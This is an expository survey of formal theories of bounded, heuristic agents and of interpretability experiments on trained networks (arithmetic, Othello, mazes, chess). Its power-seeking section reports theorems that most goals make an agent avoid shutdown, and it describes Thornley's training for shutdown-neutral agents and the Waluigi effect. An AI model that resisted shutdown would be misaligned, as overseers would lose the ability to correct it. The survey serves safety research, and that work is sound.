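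### Doing well with limited computation

An early approach keeps the idea of a best agent but looks for it only among programs that a real computer can run. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start with a machine M, the set of programs it can run and a set of environments E. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on that machine. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

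l_opt = the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E)

A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, however much computation that requires. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that scores best on its machine, and the score includes the effects of thinking too long. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but long after its clock had run out. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules, even if nobody knows which.

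The proofs are about a much simpler machine that holds a list of rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its advice. The machine runs the rules in a fixed order, and when the deadline arrives it follows the best rule it has finished. Russell and Subramanian's example is a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next one comes. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the reward by c, the best program is the rule with the highest quality − c × time.

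When the deadline is random, a quick rule gives the machine something to fall back on. Suppose three rules have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds. The highest-quality rule alone has a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the machine runs all three from fastest to slowest, it finishes the first after 2 seconds and the second after 7, but never finishes the third. The expected quality is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

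So a set of crude rules can be exactly optimal for a limited machine. But the theorems are about which program a designer should install, and gradient descent may well produce a different one. Finding the best program is also very hard for anything much more complicated than the mail sorter.

Logical induction deals with beliefs instead of actions. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 10^100-th binary digit of π is 1. Under classical decision theory, the agent can only calculate the digit, which is infeasible. A sensible agent would treat the digit as a coin flip and take the 0.6, but the laws of probability give every provable statement probability 1, which rules out this kind of uncertainty about mathematics.

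In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, mostly at MIRI, proposed a standard of rationality that a computer can meet. As Levine explains it, a logical inductor puts a price on every mathematical sentence each day, as if sentences were stocks, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. By definition, no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks only a bounded amount can make unlimited profit from these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all possible traders into one firm, limits their budgets, and each day finds prices at which the firm can make almost no money. The inductor also learns to price sentences about unpredictable digits at about one half.

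*ARCHES* identifies two gaps. The theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no useful estimate of how much computation it needs for a given task. The theory also covers only beliefs. To choose well, an agent has to judge what would happen if it took actions it won't take, and a logical inductor has no good way to learn this unless the agent sometimes acts at random.

### Rules that compete for control

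Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend this approach to choice. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each it picks an option and estimates its reward, a number between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

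- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it, and the total amount by which the hypothesis fell short of its promises in those tests must grow without limit.

If the rewards a hypothesis promises always materialize, an agent can reject it only finitely many times, so the agent's own estimates must eventually be at least as high as those promised rewards. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must then earn at least that much.

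Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one that holds an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. All hypotheses also get a small allowance, so that none is shut out of the auctions forever. Suppose one hypothesis recommends a sure 0.6 and promises 0.6, while another recommends betting on a distant digit of π and promises 0.9. The bet yields 0.5 on average, so the second hypothesis loses about 0.4 on average each time it wins the auction. It soon has too little wealth to outbid the first, except on rare occasions when it has saved enough allowance, so the agent almost always takes the sure 0.6.

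If the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed payoff, it earns at least that payoff on average in the long run, so nobody can keep taking money from it forever. It does equally well with options whose payoffs are determined but look random to it. The theory can also handle an offer that leads to a contradiction for an agent with unlimited reasoning. One option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that could predict its own choice would always want to switch. The auction agent learns to take the 1/2.

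Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. More generally, they can converge to nearly any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Because so many outcomes are possible, the theory often doesn't predict what two such agents will do.

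This result looks more like the picture in shard theory than any other in this section. Many limited rules compete, and rules that earned what they promised gain influence. When two rules conflict, the one with the highest promise wins, provided it has enough influence to back that promise. But Oesterheld and colleagues present their conditions as a standard of rationality, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces agents that meet it. The guarantees also hold only in the limit, so two agents could both qualify and behave quite differently for their first billion decisions. Each choice considers only its own immediate reward, and the agent needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help people build better systems.

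### What competence reveals about a world model

A more general approach starts with what an agent achieves. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume only that an agent is fairly good at achieving many different goals it is given. They assume nothing about how it was built or whether its preferences are coherent. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover a model of how its environment works.

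The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is how many there are. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n,

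P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible robot would succeed 80 percent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least 60 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. At large depths, the bound falls as one over the square root of depth, so quadrupling the depth halves it. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, can get the same bound with about ten times the depth.

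The proof works by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The observer tells the agent to press it 100 times and to commit, with its first action, to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If r is 5, a competent agent will probably bet on "more than 5", and if r is 90, on "at most 90". If the door opens 30 percent of the time, a perfect agent switches at r = 30, the median number of openings. The observer then estimates the probability as (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295. An imperfect agent might switch a little early or late, but if it switched at 60 it would fail far too often.

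The bound is weak for rare events. If something happens 1 percent of the time, then with δ = 0 and a depth of 101 the error bound is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the assumptions without knowing that the event can happen. This is a serious gap for safety, since people often most want to know about rare accidents.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that only pursue goals for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that it can't be extended to them. Such an agent can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

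They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. A simplified version of the procedure then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors were:

| Steps of experience | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
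|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience helped a lot. Deeper questions helped at first but made little difference beyond a depth of about 50, presumably because the agents' own knowledge had become the limit. The method still worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Across agents, the average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth they could handle, the same rate as in the theorem.

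The agents in the experiment chose their actions by planning with an explicit model that they had learned from the data. The procedure saw only their choices, so the experiment was a fair test of whether it can recover a model that is there. The experiment did not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one anyway, and the evidence for that claim is the proof.

I think this is the strongest existing theorem about heuristic agents, although it never mentions them.

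The theorem covers an agent made entirely of rules of thumb. If those rules together handle long and varied goals, they must together encode an accurate model of the environment. The theorem's main limitation for alignment is that the observer supplies the goals, so it doesn't predict what the agent will pursue when nobody has set it a goal. The proof also requires a fully observable environment, and it shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

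In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result about cause and effect. Suppose treatment A cures 80 percent of patients if a hidden variable is 1 and 20 percent if it is 0, while treatment B always cures 50 percent. If the variable is 1 with probability p, A cures 0.2 + 0.6p of the patients, so a perfect agent switches from B to A when p passes 0.5. If an experimenter varies p and sees an agent switch at 0.4, where A cures 44 percent, that agent is acting as if B cured 44 percent.

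The agent's mistake lowers the cure rate when p is between 0.4 and 0.5, by at most 6 percentage points. A worse estimate of B would lower it further, which is why competence limits how wrong the implied model can be. But a single switch point doesn't identify the error. The agent could be right about B and believe that A cures 30 percent of patients when the variable is 0. It would still switch at p = 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt combine many interventions in their proof to distinguish such cases.

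In the general theorem, the experimenter can set variables in the environment or hide some of them from the agent, and tells the agent about each change. The agent's regret, meaning how far its result falls short of the best achievable one, must stay below some limit after every change. For almost all environments of the kind the theorem covers, the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. Levine contrasts such an agent with a thermostat. A thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will make a cold room colder, because it can't track what each mechanism does. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables its score depends on, so it doesn't cover long chains of consequences.

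Both theorems show that a model can be recovered from behavior, but not how a network stores that model. An observer could learn from a network's choices how often a door opens without finding out which neurons, if any, represent doors.

### Telling goals from mistakes

The treatment example assumes that the agent wants to cure patients. Without that assumption, its switch at 0.4 has other explanations. The agent might know that B cures 50 percent of patients but have a slight preference for prescribing A, equivalent to 6 percentage points of cures. Or it might want patients to stay sick and be extremely bad at achieving that.

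Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that, in general, behavior alone can't determine both an agent's goals and how rational it is. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner that turns that function into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The same behavior could come from a perfect planner rewarded for doing exactly what the agent did, a planner that always does the worst thing and has the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards and has a reward that is always zero.

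Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that people would find reasonable, because fully describing an agent's biases takes much more space than saying that it wanted to do exactly what it did. People routinely infer each other's goals by assuming a lot about how humans think and what mistakes they make.

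The result does not contradict the theorems about world models, which avoid the problem by fixing the goal in advance. But it weakens the case for relying on behavioral experiments alone. To infer a trained system's goals, researchers need some assumption about how it falls short of pursuing them. A theory of heuristic agents could supply that assumption, but so might studying the network's internals or its training.

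### Power-seeking without optimal agents

Some theorists have tried to predict what agents will do without knowing their goals. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the argument also applies to agents that don't act optimally, as long as their decision-making process is retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect it toward other outcomes.

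The proof is a counting argument. Suppose an agent can reach four outcomes, one by shutting down and three by staying on, and someone assigns four different utilities to them. There are 24 ways to do this, and only 6 put the highest utility on shutdown. An agent that picks the best outcome therefore stays on under 18 of the 24 assignments. An agent that picks the worst outcome does too, because only 6 assignments put the lowest utility on shutdown. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that shuts down whatever the utilities are, because that agent isn't retargetable.

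*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the idea to agents that have learned some goal consistent with their training rewards and then face a new situation in which they can shut down or carry on. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to makes carrying on better. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore yields several that favor avoiding it, one for each such state. So if the possible goals are about equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

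The 2021 argument is weakest where it moves from what most goals favor to what an agent will probably do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes three objections to it. The first is that the argument supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, not the more alarming claim that agents will pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe. The second is that feasible technical fixes might remove the threat. The third is that knowing how an agent would act under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will act with the values it has. The third seems the most damaging, because developers don't choose goals at random. If they consistently reward a system for shutting down on request, it hardly matters that 18 of 24 random assignments would have favored staying on.

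Turner now also doubts that these theorems should be applied to trained networks. Training heavily favors some parameter settings over others, so counting settings doesn't tell us how probable an outcome is. In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that a network trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. The theorems are still correct, and they show that an agent can tend to avoid shutdown without being an ideal maximizer. Using them to predict how trained networks will behave would require a theory of which goals training tends to produce.

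### Predictors, subagents and distance from the ideal

Active inference, which comes from neuroscience, is the main rival to expected utility as a formal description of agents. In Levine's account, the agent has a goal distribution, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to make. It scores each possible policy by

expected surprise relative to the goal distribution − expected information gained

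and picks a policy with a low score. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. An animal whose goal distribution gives 90 percent to being warm and 10 percent to being cold finds warmth only slightly surprising (0.11) and cold very surprising (2.30). If it will be warm 95 percent of the time with a coat and 20 percent without one, its expected surprise is about 0.2 with the coat and 1.9 without, so it puts on the coat. The information term gives it a reason to explore. It also updates its beliefs only approximately, within a family simple enough to compute with.

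Active inference is more realistic about computation than the classical picture, but it departs from that picture less than it appears to. Any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten as a goal distribution, and without the information term the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent still ranks all its policies on one scale. Active inference therefore relaxes the assumption of perfect beliefs much more than the assumption of a single goal. Attempts to base measures of agency on it are at an early stage. Kapelko (2026) concedes in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* that the proposed definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

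*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) directly addresses the conflict between goals. Its model describes how an agent's parts combine, in an attempt to fill the gap that Ngo saw in shard theory. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes and prefers the outcomes it gives high probability. For each outcome, the whole agent raises each subagent's probability to the power of that subagent's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales these products to add up to 1. This method, called logarithmic pooling, corresponds to adding up scores in the last layer of a typical network.

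A subagent benefits from joining if the expected logarithm of its own probabilities is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. With only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both benefit. The pooled probability of an outcome X always lies between theirs. The subagent with the lower probability of X therefore benefits only if it already considers X more likely than not, and the other subagent benefits only if it considers X less likely than not. These conditions can't both hold, because the other subagent gives X the higher probability.

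With three outcomes, both can gain. Suppose two subagents each give 90 percent to X, but one gives 8 percent to Y and 2 percent to Z, while the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the pool gives about 92 percent to X and 4 percent to each of the others, and each subagent's score rises from about −0.375 to −0.360. Pooling raises the probability of X, which they agree on, and averages out their differences over Y and Z. Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of subagents are incompatible, meaning that no choice of weights makes all of them better off.

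Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. Suppose training increases the weight of a benevolent subagent, Luigi, while keeping the model's overall behavior close to what it was. Something must then cancel most of Luigi's added influence, so either other well-behaved subagents lose weight or an opposed one, Waluigi, gains it. They also prove that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small overall change in the model.

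The first of these results depends mostly on the assumption that overall behavior barely changes. If developers let behavior move as far as Luigi pushes it, no Waluigi is needed. Lee and colleagues say that the names are heuristic labels for parts of a probability model and needn't match anything identifiable in a real network. One of their theorems shows that any distribution can be split into subagents in endlessly many ways, so the model describes how given parts would combine but doesn't show which parts a network has. Armstrong and Mindermann found much the same problem with goals.

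Another option is to measure how far an agent falls short of ideal rationality. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true value in the deployment environment. The loss from any other action is the difference in value, and the agent's risk is the sum of its expected losses over an episode. Developers can only estimate this risk from training. Qian and colleagues bound the gap between the estimate and the true risk by the sum of two terms. The first grows with the difference between the training and deployment environments, and the second depends mainly on how flexible the agent's value functions are and how much it has trained.

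They tested the theory on two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking, with a standard learning algorithm and five runs per setting. During training, the game sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. More frequent replacements led to a larger gap in the normal game, consistent with the theory. Penalizing large network weights, which limits the network's flexibility, cut the gap at the best setting from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. But a stronger penalty did not always reduce the gap more. In Cliff Walking, a penalty a thousand times weaker than the best one left the gap unchanged at 206.7, while an even weaker one reduced it to 162.7.

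The bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more training, so it stays above zero even with unlimited data and identical environments. A more basic limitation is that an agent's distance from the ideal doesn't show why it falls short. Two agents can lose the same amount of value, one by being clumsy and the other by reliably pursuing something its developers didn't intend, and that difference is most of what matters for alignment.

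### A training method from decision theory

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has used decision theory differently, to decide what kind of imperfect agent to build. He wants an agent that does useful work and never resists being shut down. Earlier theorems suggested that this is difficult because, under a few plausible conditions, an agent will almost always prefer either an earlier or a later shutdown. Even if it is indifferent between the two, a slight improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

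One of those conditions is the Completeness axiom, which Thornley proposes giving up. People's preferences are often mildly incomplete. For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of utilities fits this pattern. Thornley's agents would also have incomplete preferences. They would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives were.

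Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent acts as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. Suppose a long life is worth 100 and a short one 10, and resisting shutdown lowers either value by 1 but raises the chance of a long life from 10 to 90 percent. An ordinary maximizer resists, because the expected value of resisting is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 9 = 90, while that of allowing shutdown is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. Resisting gives 99 instead of 100 in a long life and 9 instead of 10 in a short one, so the agent allows the shutdown. This holds even if the agent values making paperclips.

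One objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to money pumps. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but for engineering purposes it is enough that developers can train an agent to do it.

Training an agent to choose at random takes some care, since in a standard fully observable task some non-random policy is always optimal. The method gives the agent less reward for repeating a life length from a recent episode, and prevents it from remembering what it chose. In a simplified version with two episodes, the agent gets a reward of 1 in each, but only 0.5 in the second if it chooses the same length as in the first. An agent that always picks the short life gets 1.5 in total, while one that chooses by coin flip averages 1.75, which is the best it can do without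 memory.

Researchers score the result on Usefulness, how well the agent achieves its goal, and Neutrality, how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that picks one length 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. Thornley and coauthors first got good results with simple reinforcement-learning agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues then used this method to train deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares, and that the agents scored close to the best possible on both measures.

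In gridworlds, which are very simple, it is clear when an agent's life ends and how long it lasted. Both are less clear for an AI system that runs as many copies or hands its work to a successor. Still, Thornley used axioms to prove a theorem, designed a reward function based on it, and trained agents that behaved as intended. Most theoretical work on agents has not gone that far. It helped that Thornley could choose which property the agents should have. Predicting which properties ordinary training will produce is harder, and applying the theorems there requires experiments to find out which assumptions real networks satisfy.

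## Experiments on how trained networks make their choices

Theorists can prove that an agent made of competing rules would do well, but only experiments can show whether training produces such agents. A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another, and the last list determines the output. To study the activations in between, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from them, such as the network's next move. They also ablate parts of the network, usually by setting activations to zero, or patch them, which means replacing activations with those the network produced for a different input. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it, which ablation and patching can test.

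Most of the studies below ask whether a network's decisions come from a compact algorithm, such as searching ahead, or from many narrow rules.

### Arithmetic and Othello

Children learn one procedure for subtraction that works for any two numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models learn a similarly general procedure for arithmetic. They studied four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model received prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and had to answer immediately with a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes.

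The researchers patched one component at a time to locate the part of Llama3-8B that does arithmetic. This part accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on arithmetic prompts. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons per operation, roughly 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the answers in that range.

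No single rule like this gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favors answers from 150 to 180, another favors answers that end in 8, and a third favors answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number that fits all three is 158, which is the correct answer.

An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to some rule. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could still solve many of the covered problems because each one falls under several unrelated rules. Removing neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

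The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. So a list of a model's rules doesn't predict its mistakes unless it includes how strongly each rule supports an answer.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, which let the researchers follow the rules as they formed. The final rules appeared gradually, but in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, rules already accounted for most of the correct answers. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

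Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories after looking at the neurons, and they warn that they may have imposed human ideas on the network. These models read 226 as one token, whereas the method taught in school works digit by digit, so a model that reads single digits might work differently. A model that can write out its working, as current ones do, could follow the school method step by step even if it used a bag of rules to compute each step.

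OthelloGPT is much smaller, with 25 million parameters. Researchers trained it on lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello to predict legal next moves. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change sides. The network's input contains only moves, but a linear probe can read the state of every square on the board from its activations.

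In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two coauthors concluded that OthelloGPT probably works out the state of the board from many local rules. One rule is roughly "if someone plays A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule gives the wrong answer whenever B4 or C4 belongs to the player whose turn it is, and later layers must then correct the mistake.

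The results for legal moves are similar. For 75 percent of the 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal, the researchers found a neuron in one of three layers that almost perfectly detects a small group of patterns. The group includes the pattern in question, and every pattern in it allows the same move. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only about 1.5 percent on average. Removing them from the last layer raised it by 15 percent, so those neurons suppress moves. About once in 10,000 predictions, the network's top choice is an illegal move, which a short program following the rules of the game would never choose.

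The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. They worried that the network is far too large for its task, so it could memorize rules that a smaller network would have to compress.

A commenter raised the deeper problem that finding a long list of rules in a network doesn't show that no short description exists. An ordinary program can check for legal moves with a short loop over the board. If parallel hardware ran all the checks at once, an observer would see many apparently unrelated local checks, although a few lines of code had generated them all. The 1,036 patterns are somewhat similar, since a single sentence about trapping pieces generates every one. For a theorist, whether something short generates the list matters more than the list's length.

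### A maze network with two goals

Arithmetic and listing legal moves don't involve much of a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of shard theory, which posits context-dependent influences on decisions. Turner, who co-founded the theory, supervised the project.

The network, with 3.5 million parameters, had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese anywhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner. The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to these two places separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right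 82.4 percent of the time on mazes not used to fit it, which removes a bit more than a third of the errors made by always predicting "cheese".

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the team controlled for path length. This is odd for an agent that weighs cheese against walking, because it has to walk around the walls. Shard theory fits better, since nearby cheese seems to activate a cheese-seeking influence however long the path is. The team saw mostly the same effects in more than a dozen networks trained with cheese in regions of other sizes.

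Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, tracked the cheese. The team replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value often drew the network toward the matching part of the maze. But moving the real cheese there drew it more strongly than any of these edits, so the team had evidently not found the whole mechanism.

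The team calculated how the presence of cheese changes the network's activations. Subtracting this difference made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the corresponding difference for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. These results surprised the team, which had no theory of how the two influences combine. Such a theory should predict asymmetries like this. The study is decent evidence that a trained network can have several context-dependent goals. It is much weaker evidence about how the network chooses when those goals conflict, and even the best statistical model got about one choice in six wrong.

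### A pattern that theory predicted

In the three studies above, researchers looked inside a network, described what they saw and then tested the description. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead started with a mathematical theory of prediction, derived what a network's activations should look like, and then checked whether the activations matched.

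The theory, called computational mechanics, describes what an ideal observer has to keep track of in order to predict a sequence. Suppose a hidden machine endlessly repeats three steps: it prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who knows how the machine works, but not which step comes next, starts with a probability of 1/3 for each step. After seeing a symbol x, the observer updates this belief by the rule

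new belief = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is a table of the chances that the machine prints x while moving from one given step to another.

If the first symbol is a 1, it came either from the fixed 1 (with weight 1/3) or from the random step (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The random step follows the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 follows the random step. So the observer gives probability 2/3 to the random step coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second symbol is also a 1, only the random step can have printed it, so the observer is sure that a 0 comes next.

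Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol. If the first two symbols are 01 or 10, the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01 the fourth symbol is certain to be 0, while after 10 it is 1 three times out of four. An observer who dropped the distinction would make worse predictions later, so the theory implies that a good predictor keeps it. The experiment tested this idea on a harder example:

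1. Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.
2. They calculated the ideal observer's belief after each possible sequence. Together the points form an intricate fractal, a shape with similar structure at smaller and smaller scales.
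3. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol. It saw only the symbols, never the hidden states or the beliefs.
4. For every input, they recorded the 64 activations in its last layer. Using linear regression, they looked for a flat, two-dimensional slice of this 64-dimensional space that matched the calculated beliefs.
5. They plotted the activations in that slice, and the fractal appeared.

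To test whether a regression could find a fractal in almost anything, the researchers kept the fractal but shuffled which point belonged to which input. The regression then put all the inputs at the center of the triangle. When they fitted it to 20 percent of the inputs with the correct beliefs, the fractal still appeared in the other 80 percent. It emerged gradually as the network trained, and the match improved along with the network's predictions.

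A second process prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about this process, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). In this case the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. The theory doesn't specify where in the network the beliefs should be.

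A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a description fitted afterward, because it had more chances to fail. Suppose a researcher can think of 20 descriptions of a network, each with an independent 5 percent chance of fitting by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, so a good fit means little. A researcher who commits to one description beforehand has only a 5 percent chance of a lucky match. Shai and colleagues could calculate the position of every point from the process alone. Success at the task did not guarantee the result, since Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

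In the main early extension that Shai and colleagues mention, Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which have a different design from transformers. The processes in the original experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it. The theory did not yet predict what the network would keep. The researchers also showed that the beliefs are present but did not find out how the network updates them.

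A larger limitation for a theory of heuristic agents is that these networks make predictions and do not pursue goals. The experiment makes it more plausible that a clean theory can describe what trained networks keep track of, but it gives no evidence about which of two conflicting rules will control an action.

### Chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines the network with a separate program that searches through future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network alone. The network picks a move from a single position without any outside search, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

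The researchers wanted positions that simple rules could not easily solve, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a single best line that includes at least a winning move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. To test whether Leela represents that second move before making the first, they patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

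One part of the network, an attention head, often carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Erasing the single number that controls this connection generally did more harm than erasing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe correctly predicted where the second move would land 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when applied to a copy of Leela with random weights.

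Jenner and colleagues did not work out the algorithm or test whether Leela compares different lines of play, and they chose positions likely to require looking ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, addressed some of these limitations and found that Leela also represents the player's third and fourth moves, though more weakly. In positions with two good options, disturbing the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other.

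But the mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The head that Jenner's team found mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. A different head mattered more in some longer lines without checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether the mechanism is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

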